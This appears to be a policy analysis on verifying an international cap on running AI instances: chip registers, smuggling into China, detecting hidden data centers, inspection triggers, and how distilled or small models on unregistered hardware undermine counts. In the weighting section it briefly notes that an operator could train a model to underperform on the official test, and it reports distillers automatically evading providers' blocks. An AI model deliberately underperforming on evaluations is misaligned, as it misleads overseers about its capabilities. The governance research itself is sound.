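A search for buildings would also waste a lot of effort. More than 80% of data-center electricity in 2024 went to work other than AI, so most sites inspectors visited would contain no AI chips. Some would house classified government networks, where no government would welcome foreign inspectors. Chip production is easier to watch because it is concentrated in a few plants.

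Scher and Thiergart worried that a state could divide 100,000 H100s among 20 sites and link them for one training run, perhaps at an extra cost of 30%. They gave that figure as an example of what a state would tolerate, and they weren't sure how well training across distant sites would work at large scale.

Sites can run instances without exchanging data with each other, which strengthens the case for tracking chips when the limit is on instances. With newer hardware, 6 megawatts would power about 60 GB200 racks, enough for 48,000 instances at 800 per rack or 174,000 at the density in SemiAnalysis' tests. Twenty such sites could run about 1 million to 3.5 million instances.

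### Chips the register would start without

The argument for tracking chips is weaker in China, which designs and makes some of its own. Huawei is the leading designer, and SMIC makes advanced chips. American inspectors would have to enter Chinese plants and count their output, or estimate it from the machinery, wafers and memory the plants buy.

Such estimates can be badly wrong if a company has stockpiled parts. IFP's *The H20 Problem* describes how weak oversight at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, left Huawei with a sizable stock of advanced dies, the bare silicon that is packaged into chips. Planned export controls on high-bandwidth memory also leaked nearly six months before they took effect in December 2024, and Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. A register that began with finished chips would miss both stocks, and Huawei could assemble them later without ordering anything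 that an inspector might notice. The register therefore has to include dies and memory too.

Chips already sold are a larger problem. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart recommended that governments start tracking resales of H100s before any agreement existed. They also suggested tax incentives for universities and small companies to move their chips into large data centers, so that inspectors would have fewer owners to visit. Each year without a register adds to the chips that inspectors would later have to trace through invoices.

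### How accounting fails now

US export controls are the closest we have to a test of chip accounting. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and sellers are supposed to know their customers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

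Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first adds up alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains (about 282,000 H100-equivalents), then corrects for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by how much each sells. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, which are fairly close for such different methods, although both rely partly on reporting about the same chips.

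The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any correction for false allegations, 282,000 would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% is detected and 2.8 million if 10% is.

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the Washington nonprofit C4ADS, uses government, trade and company records to trace three supply routes for AI chips. In the first, Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers bundled the chips into multimillion-dollar contracts and routed them through companies without the proper credentials. In the second, 50 shipments went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The third involves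 companies with obscure ownership, above all Megaspeed, the Singapore firm whose purchases Nvidia had reported incompletely to the US government.

The different kinds of evidence found very different amounts:

| Evidence | What it found | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese procurement records (Kondi) | 56 chips, worth $1.7 million | Covers six months and only documents that name the chip |
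| Southeast Asian trade records (Kondi) | 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million | Misses shipments with a false or vague description |
| Megaspeed's imports compared with a count at its sites (Epoch AI) | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | The missing chips may not have gone to China |
| US indictment of Supermicro employees (Epoch AI) | Servers worth $2.5 billion, or about 80,000 chips | The indictment is explicit about only $510 million worth reaching China |

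The 56 chips wouldn't fill one 72-chip rack. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the two much larger cases support this. Public records can prove that a route exists, but they don't reliably show how many chips moved along it.

A treaty would require the kind of comparison made for Megaspeed, but on a larger scale. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites, leaving more than a third unaccounted for. Nobody has shown where the rest went, so Epoch AI allows that none may have been diverted. Under a chain-of-custody system, Megaspeed would have had to account for each missing chip by serial number.

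In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the intermediary couldn't have stored or used all the servers it ordered. Eighty thousand chips would need at least 80 megawatts. Even a regulator who knew nothing about the smuggling network could have compared the orders with the buyer's electricity contract.

A visit at the time of installation isn't much protection against smuggling. A broker called William told reporters that a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

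For a cap on instances, the types of chip matter almost as much as the total. Based on the agent test, the median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents could run about 900,000 agents if the chips were all H200s and 15 million if they were all in GB300 racks. Epoch AI thinks about half of the 2025 total was Blackwell chips, but smugglers may not get the full benefit of these newer chips. The operation that reportedly supplied the Chinese developer DeepSeek used eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport and maintain than whole racks, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*.

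These cases mostly involve companies and brokers, but a treaty would have to withstand evasion by a state. On November 21, 2026, the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, had been working for at least two years to overcome Western export restrictions. The Hitavada's *China’s spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026) summarizes the report, which cites current and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. It describes a working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, that helps Chinese companies obtain and smuggle chips and gathers intelligence on the supply chain. China has called related espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

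If the report is right, detection rates for ordinary fraud probably overstate the chance of catching chip smugglers who have an intelligence agency's help. An agency can supply false identities and warn smugglers about investigations. Its knowledge of the supply chain would also help it find a register's weakest points.

### Searching for sites

When chip records don't add up, someone has to look for the missing chips. Satellite images can show new buildings, substations, generators and cooling equipment. This works well for the largest data centers, which cover huge areas and use as much electricity as a city. But the images can't show whether an existing building with another purpose contains chips. Infrared images can show heat, which is what nearly all the electricity used by chips becomes. But a 6-megawatt hall of AI chips gives off about as much heat as a 6-megawatt hall of ordinary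 servers, and many factories give off more.

Cooling might reveal more, because some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, which may look different from the outside. But Scher and Thiergart expect a state to be able to hide the difference, and some H100s are air-cooled anyway. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. All the evidence in the smuggling table comes from documents, court filings or counts on the ground, not images.

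Electricity records are also better at exposing large data centers than small ones. A 100-megawatt connection is hard to explain away, but a utility might not notice an extra 6 megawatts at an industrial site that already uses 50. If the state owns the grid company, it can also alter the records. Foreign inspectors would learn more from comparing several sources, such as the utility's bills, purchases of transformers and the declared equipment at the site, because hiding a data center would then require falsifying all of them consistently.

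Documents have revealed sites that investigators missed. Bloomberg found Chinese plans for 39 data centers with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, including projects in Xinjiang, according to 3DTested's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. People familiar with US investigations hadn't heard of the Xinjiang projects and doubted that any organized network could supply more than 100,000 such chips to one country. Plans don't prove that the chips arrived, but Epoch AI's later estimate of about 466,000 smuggled chips suggests that they were too confident about the total. A state hiding a project from treaty inspectors would presumably not publish its plans.

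On-site inspections give much better evidence if inspectors know where to go and can return without notice. The Information has reported that smugglers set up "phantom data centers" abroad to pass inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had no evidence of them. Even if the report is wrong, the trick is obvious, and inspectors could counter it with cameras, seals, repeat visits or the location checks that some chips now support.

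### How much a state could hide

The most detailed public estimates of a hidden AI project come from the supplements to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development. Under the scenario's Plan A, the two countries control new chips at the factory, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all chips to data centers that the other country can audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, says this is expected to find all but 1.5% of chips.

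The underlying model assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could then hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The scenario puts the world total at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The main story assumes a hidden project with around 500,000.

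Such a percentage can differ greatly depending on whether it refers to the world's chips or to China's. Alexander writes that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5% of China's chips. But Epoch AI's smuggling figures imply that China had only about 9% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same, hidden chips amounting to 1.4% of the world total would be about 16% of China's, and inspectors would see only 84%. A cap on what each state may run should use the national percentage.

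Past smuggling also makes the range look optimistic. Smugglers had probably moved 3% of the world's computing power into China by the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the range. The comparison is imperfect, because smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from treaty inspectors. China might declare them in exchange for an amnesty, and factory controls would stop the flow of new ones. But if China didn't declare them, the sales records used to trace chips would often lead to a shell company in another country.

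Plan A is meant to work even if China hides some chips. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage and set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. Its reasoning is that computing power drives progress, and the hidden project would have a tiny fraction of what the legal ones had. The scenario also restricts improvements in algorithms, because a covert project can copy an idea far more easily than it can obtain another million chips. In the scenario, better lie detectors and monitoring make a surviving covert project very unlikely by 2040.

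Hidden computing that is tolerable for ten years under a limit on training could break a limit on instances immediately. At 800 instances per GB200 rack, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents could run about 2.2 million instances on the day the cap took effect. Negotiators could set each side's declared limit below the number they would actually accept, to leave room for what the other side might be hiding.

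Critics have mostly attacked the assumption about algorithms. In the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one commenter argued that researchers might well discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that restrictions on giant data centers wouldn't stop them from publishing it. Another replied that around 90% of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power, so small groups are unlikely to make such a discovery. A third was more worried about governments, which can build larger covert projects than anyone else and would also know about secret discoveries under some proposed rules.

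The disagreement also affects a count of instances. If a new algorithm let each chip run ten times as many instances, the same hidden chips would add ten times as many to the count. Clusters too small to register would also become important if the method were efficient enough.

The scenario's team isn't very sure of its estimates either. In *Plan A*, a list of research questions published the day after the scenario, Larsen (2026) says that many of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains, but thinks more work could improve the estimates considerably.

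### Six layers, three of them made of people

Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking what operators declare and checking that they haven't left anything out. The second task includes finding hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. They propose six methods, which they call layers. Three rely on hardware and three on people.

| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
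|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps protected records of its own activity | Unsolved technical problems and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips for comparison with declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use show whether declared work adds up | Probably need separate trusted computers for the analysis |
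| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations through protected, non-public channels | Depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Depend on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, hacking and intercepted communications | Third parties have trouble checking the results |

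The three hardware layers could cover undeclared chips only if they covered every chip from the factory onward. A tap or sensor provides no information about a chip it isn't attached to, and a chip's own security features don't help if its owner never connects it to the verifier.

People can reveal a site that no device is monitoring. A hidden data center needs buyers, drivers, electricians and technicians, and some of them may realize what the building is for. If each person independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the formula used for random checks gives a 92% chance of at least one report with 500 people and 22% with 50. A state can lower the chance of a report by employing fewer people and telling most of them a cover story. It can also choose people who are loyal or frightened, which reduces everyone's chance of reporting together, so the formula would overstate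 the chance of a report. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from the state itself, and any agreement that relied on reports from inside an authoritarian country would need such protections.

The three personnel layers can also fail together. Suppose each has a 50% chance of finding a hidden site. If they are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%. But if the state puts the project in a closed military town where inspectors can't interview anyone and staff have no outside contacts, all three layers become less likely to find it. Interviews with purchasing staff at known companies would still help, because the project had to get its chips from somewhere.

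Personnel methods could start sooner than most of the others. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, and one country can gather intelligence without the other's permission. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. Their findings could be hard to use in public, since revealing how an agency found a site might expose its source, and a state accused on secret evidence can deny the accusation.

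Baker and colleagues designed their verification layers for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which suits large training runs. But an operator could exceed an instance cap for just a weekend, and a whistleblower or intelligence agency probably wouldn't act in time, although the chips would normally have to be in place for much longer.

### Inspections that no state has to request

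An agreement might give states the right to demand an inspection of a suspicious site, often called a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to use this right when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. An accusation can damage relations even if it is true. The researchers therefore propose that anomalies in computing data trigger some inspections automatically.

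Andersson Sundén and colleagues drew on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the states inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with more members used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, and these institutions relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states inspecting each other. They conclude that a broad AI treaty would need its own inspectorate, with continuous monitoring as the main method and visits to follow up on what the monitoring detects.

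The monitoring network would collect data from power grids, semiconductor exports and cloud services, and voluntary readings from operators. An inspection might begin automatically if a site used 6 megawatts more than its declared equipment could draw, or if the discrepancy in a country's chip accounts exceeded some threshold. Neither trigger would catch an operator that tripled the number of instances on declared chips without changing its power use, so automatic triggers would be most useful for finding undeclared hardware.

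The threshold for an inspection would need careful testing. If the network checked 2,000 data centers every day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would cause 20 unnecessary inspections a day, or 7,300 a year. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year. Checking weekly averages at the same error rate would reduce unnecessary inspections to about 1,040 a year, but it would also give a cheater up to a week before anyone noticed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the calibration to later work.

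A state could still refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define refusal as a violation, and that others may take it as a sign of something worse, as happens in nuclear nonproliferation. These consequences would make an automatic trigger much more forceful, but a false alarm at a secret military site could then cause a diplomatic crisis. Negotiators might agree in advance on limited access to such sites, for example letting inspectors check the power cables and cooling equipment without entering the server rooms.

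Any inspectorate would also have trouble hiring. Inspectors at the nuclear agency and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. Matching serial numbers and metering cables takes less specialized skill than judging what a model is doing, so the inspectorate could probably afford the people it needs to begin searching for hidden chips.

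## Small and distilled models on unmonitored hardware

Inspectors can't visit every office and university laboratory that owns a few accelerators, so any register needs a minimum number of chips below which owners don't have to list them. This exemption matters because useful AI can run outside large data centers, and developers keep getting the same ability out of smaller models, partly through distillation.

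In distillation, a developer trains one model, usually a small one, on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights, only its replies to many prompts (and its reasoning, if possible). The developer throws out the poor replies and trains the small model to write text similar to the rest.

A distilled model can make an instance count based on declared chips inaccurate, because each rack can run more instances of it than of a larger model. It can also run on hardware too small to register, and the count misses those instances.

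### More instances on the same chips

A model's arithmetic per token is proportional to its active parameters, the weights it uses for that token. If arithmetic is what limits a rack, then at the same speed

new count ≈ old count × (old active parameters ÷ new active parameters).

Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters. If an operator replaced it with a distilled model that had 3.2 billion, the highest modeled density would rise from 11,400 to 114,000 instances per rack. The chips would perform about the same number of operations.

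Memory breaks this proportion, because every context needs its own space:

instances ≤ (total memory − memory for weights) ÷ memory per context.

Suppose the distilled model's weights take up 50 gigabytes, a tenth of Kimi's 500, but each 8,000-token context still needs 0.28 gigabytes. A GB200 rack with 13.4 terabytes could then hold about 47,700 contexts. The count would rise about fourfold instead of tenfold. A small model's contexts may need less memory than Kimi's, or more, since Kimi compresses its contexts and many models don't.

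Long inputs also weaken the proportion, because the work of comparing tokens with one another depends on the number of layers and other design features. In Epoch AI's model of the rack, reading 8,000 tokens takes about one millisecond per request, and the weights account for roughly 0.7 milliseconds of that. Cutting only the time due to the weights to a tenth would make reading less than three times as fast, though a small model usually has fewer layers, which reduces the comparison work as well. At 128,000 tokens, comparisons take up most of the time, so the number of active parameters is a poor guide to the instance count.

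### How fast the required size is falling

Most measurements track the cost of a given ability, which is only indirectly related to model size. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* estimates that this cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Some of the saving comes from cheaper hardware, which wouldn't help an operator if an agreement had frozen its stock of chips.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that, for a fixed benchmark score, hardware gives about 1.3 times more performance per dollar each year, and better algorithms cut the cost of open-weight models by a further factor of about 3. If the algorithmic rate held, an operator could run about nine times as many instances of equal ability on the same chips after two years. According to the paper, the estimate comes from a narrow set of open models over a short period, and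 the rate depends strongly on the score chosen.

Estimates for training vary even more. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. These figures are only a loose guide to how many instances an actor can run, because a model that needs less computing power to train doesn't always need less to run.

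Progress is also uneven across tasks. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 model versions to estimate the best score a developer could expect from a given pretraining budget. On four of six benchmarks, limits estimated from earlier models still fit later ones well. In mathematical reasoning, the best score for a given budget kept rising.

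Two distilled models show more directly how size affects performance. DeepSeek made both by training small Qwen models on outputs of its large R1 models. Epoch AI lists their scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge.

| Distilled model | Released | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% |
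| DeepSeek R1 0528 (Qwen3 8B) | May 2025 | 8.2 billion | 61% | 74% |

The model size needed for these scores fell by three-quarters in four months, although one pair of models doesn't establish a trend. At half a byte per weight, the smaller model's weights would take up only about 4 gigabytes. According to the same analysis, a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could, in August 2025, run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier.

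### How far open-weight models trail

An actor with unregistered chips can download an open-weight model instead of distilling one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far each open-weight model lags by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on one index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind by this measure. The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

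Both figures could understate the lag, since closed developers may have reached those scores earlier with private models. Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

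The gap between public and private test scores suggests that some models do less well on unfamiliar tasks than their published scores imply. Similarly, Epoch AI finds that heavily distilled models are more brittle overall but do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so part of the measured fall in cost may be an artifact. It also expects that models below some size can't be good general agents, however they are distilled, though nobody has established what that size is.

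These losses matter most for long, varied tasks, where an agent must recover from its own mistakes. A brittle model may be good enough for routine work. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive automation, while developers of closed models may pull ahead by training on user feedback. A government worried about job losses would therefore have reason to count small models, even if they posed little danger when used for hacking or research.

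### What the registration threshold was meant to stop

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed the strictest threshold. Its draft treaty would prohibit clusters above 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a task together. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

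The original threshold covered only computing power, which left a gap for distributed training. The DiLoCo family of methods lets separate clusters train their own copies of a model and combine the results only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. Each cluster normally has to hold a whole copy, which gives an evader a reason to choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their computing power. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, gives the example of 50 older A100 chips, which together have slightly less computing power than 16 H100s but about three times as much memory, at 4,000 gigabytes.

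MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) announced a second limit in April. A cluster must now also be registered if its accelerators together have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. In Rahman's simulations, this cuts the largest model that one unregistered cluster can train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many clusters to train a model of the same quality. Rahman estimates that this adds roughly 50% to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run, while the earlier announcement described the cost as nearly doubling.

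The new limit restricts running models much less than training them. Training requires storing much more than the weights, and Rahman's figure of 91 billion parameters in 1,280 gigabytes works out to about 14 bytes per parameter. Running a model can take as little as half a byte per parameter. The same cluster could therefore hold the weights of a model with about 2.5 trillion parameters, 28 times the size of the largest model it could train.

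Ergo, the best American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up about 550 gigabytes at half a byte each. An owner could therefore run it without registering any chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*) and would need about 1,400 gigabytes. It would fit only if someone rounded its weights more heavily, which would probably reduce its quality.

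Barnett considers inference substantially harder to restrict than training, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run it. If someone released a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks it very likely that the model could run on an unmonitored cluster.

### How many instances fit below the limit

Suppose an owner has 16 H100s, exactly at both limits, and runs Kimi K2.6. The model's weights take up 500 of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory, leaving 780. At 0.28 gigabytes for each 8,000-token context, that is room for about 2,800 contexts.

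The cluster also has to read those contexts quickly enough. If it has the same ratio of memory bandwidth to capacity as a GB200 rack, it can move about 55 terabytes per second. With all 2,800 contexts active, each pass through the model reads nearly the full 1,280 gigabytes, which takes 23 milliseconds and gives each instance 43 tokens per second. With Epoch AI's calibration of 30% of the rated bandwidth plus a delay of 5 milliseconds, a pass takes about 83 milliseconds, and each instance gets only 12 tokens per second.

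Speculative decoding could bring the speed back up to around 36 tokens per second. Epoch AI finds that the best versions triple generation speed when bandwidth is the bottleneck, which is the case for agents whose contexts the cluster has already processed. If every 1,000-token reply needs 8,000 tokens of new input, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, because the model performs at least 576 billion operations per output token, counting the input. Rahman lists 16 H100s at 31.7 quadrillion low-precision operations per second. At 65% of that rate, they could serve about 1,000 instances at 35 tokens per second each.

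| Limit considered | Instances | Tokens per second for each |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 2,800 | Not specified |
| Bandwidth at its rated value | 2,800 | 43 |
| Bandwidth with Epoch AI's corrections | 2,800 | 12 |
| The same, with speculative decoding and little fresh input | 2,800 | About 36 |
| Arithmetic, with 8,000 tokens of fresh input per reply | At most 1,000 | 35 |

A cluster too small to register could therefore run 1,000 or more instances of a trillion-parameter model, though a few hundred may be more realistic with ordinary software. SemiAnalysis' tests gave 2,900 instances for a whole rack at about 35 tokens per second, and this cluster has roughly a tenth of a rack's memory and computing power.

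The distilled model with a tenth of Kimi's weights would leave enough memory for about 4,400 contexts. Compute might allow 10,000, so memory would again keep the count well below the tenfold increase.

This hardware is easy to overlook because it draws little power. Parshall's figure of 10.2 kilowatts for an eight-chip server implies about 20 kilowatts for the whole cluster, a fifth of what one GB200 rack draws. Older chips would be even cheaper. At Rahman's price of $7,000 each, 16 A100s would cost $112,000 and have the same memory, but less than a third of the computing power.

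A thousand such H100 clusters would cost around $500 million and could run about a million instances, as many as the example operator declares on its 1,250 racks. Distributed training would require connections between the clusters, and inspectors who found one might trace the others. Clusters that only run separate instances don't need those connections. Rahman recommends whistleblower programs and checks on purchases, which would still help against a single owner, because buying 16,000 H100s and installing them in a thousand places takes a lot of people. These methods don't help if a thousand unrelated companies each own one cluster. None of them would have broken the registration rule, but the world would have about a million more instances than the declared total.

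### Why distillation is hard to police

An agreement might try to keep strong models' abilities out of small ones. A dispute between the United States and several Chinese developers suggests how difficult that would be.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*). They allege, for example, that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale of these campaigns and to the violation of American companies' terms of use.

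According to the agencies, the six companies spread their requests across developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide users' details. They also used a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams. When a provider blocked one route, software switched automatically to another.

Ten billion tokens would be about one two-thousandth of the 19 trillion that OpenAI could produce in a day, by Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate. A buyer could spread the ten billion over many months and several providers, so each provider would see only a small part.

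*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that a Moonshot representative attributed K3's gains to original changes in the model's architecture and denied that it was a distilled copy. The article adds that K3.1 Pro improved even after American developers had tightened their defenses. This is some evidence that Moonshot doesn't depend entirely on distillation, but the company could also have used data it had already collected or found ways around the new defenses.

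Outsiders can't yet tell how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector. Anthropic separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven China-based developers, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't measure that contribution. A verifier examining a small model would face the same problem, because its weights don't include a record of where its training text came from.

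### What an agreement could do

To keep a 500-gigabyte model off unregistered hardware, negotiators would have to lower the registration threshold to below 500 gigabytes of memory, or around six H100s. Many research workstations with four to eight GPUs and ordinary eight-chip servers, which the current limit exempts, would then need registration. The limit would also have to keep falling. If the memory needed for a given ability shrank threefold each year, a limit of 1,280 gigabytes would have to drop to about 47 after three years, which is less than a single H100 holds. Barnett warns that lower limits make tracking harder and more intrusive, and that governing AI through computing power would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a dangerous model. One consumer GPU would be enough to run such a model before it was enough to train one.

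Even a low memory limit might miss some hardware. Rahman's version applies to high-bandwidth memory, but gaming cards and rendering farms use a cheaper kind called GDDR. Those machines could still exceed the limit on computing power, but the memory limit wouldn't restrict the size of the models they run.

**Weight each instance by capability.** Negotiators could let a weak model use up less of the allowance:

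weighted count = sum of (instances of each model × that model's weight).

Suppose an operator has a cap of one million weighted instances and runs 500,000 instances of a frontier model, each counted as 1, and 3 million instances of a distilled model. If each distilled instance counts as 0.1, the total is 800,000, which is under the cap. If each counts as 0.3, the total is 1.4 million, which is over it. Whether the operator complied would depend on the weight chosen, even if both sides agreed on how many instances of each model were running.

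Benchmark scores aren't suitable weights. On the index Raschka uses, Ergo scores 323 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 368, but Ergo doesn't necessarily do 88% as much work or pose 88% as much risk. Barnett considers it difficult to translate benchmark results into a level of risk at all. Distilled models score well on benchmarks, which could make their weights too high for long tasks. An operator could also make a model's weight too low by training it to do badly on the official test. A model can do better if it spends more tokens on a problem, so its weight would depend on how the operator runs it.

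Active parameters would be easier to verify than capability. But weighting by active parameters comes close to capping computation, and the same allowance would permit more capability every year as small models improved. Weighting by capability would be inappropriate for a cap motivated by the moral status of AIs, unless negotiators believed that moral status rises with capability.

**Restricting access to strong models' outputs.** The American agencies recommend that developers detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the replies they send to suspected distillers, and share information with other providers. These steps could make distillation more expensive, but they could also give worse answers to customers who are wrongly suspected, and they don't affect outputs that a company has already collected. Open-weight models are a larger gap, because anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi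 K3.1 Pro privately and distill from it without sending a request to any provider. A state with its own frontier model can also distill without using an outside provider.

An agreement could exempt models below a certain size, wherever they run. This would spare inspectors much work on chatbots and routine office software. But operators would have a strong incentive to move work to models just below the size threshold, and they could still run those models as large groups of agents, which the cap is partly meant to limit. The threshold would also go out of date quickly if a gaming card can run a model as capable as last year's best.

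Exempting small clusters while still counting small models on registered chips seems the better compromise. If an operator tripled its instances in a declared data center by switching to a distilled model, inspectors would count the extra instances. The count would still miss instances on unregistered hardware, and that error could be large. If clusters at the size limit held 1% of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, there would be 12,500 such clusters, and at 1,000 instances per cluster they could run about 12 million instances. Nobody has published a good estimate of the real share, and negotiators would need one before deciding how much to exempt.
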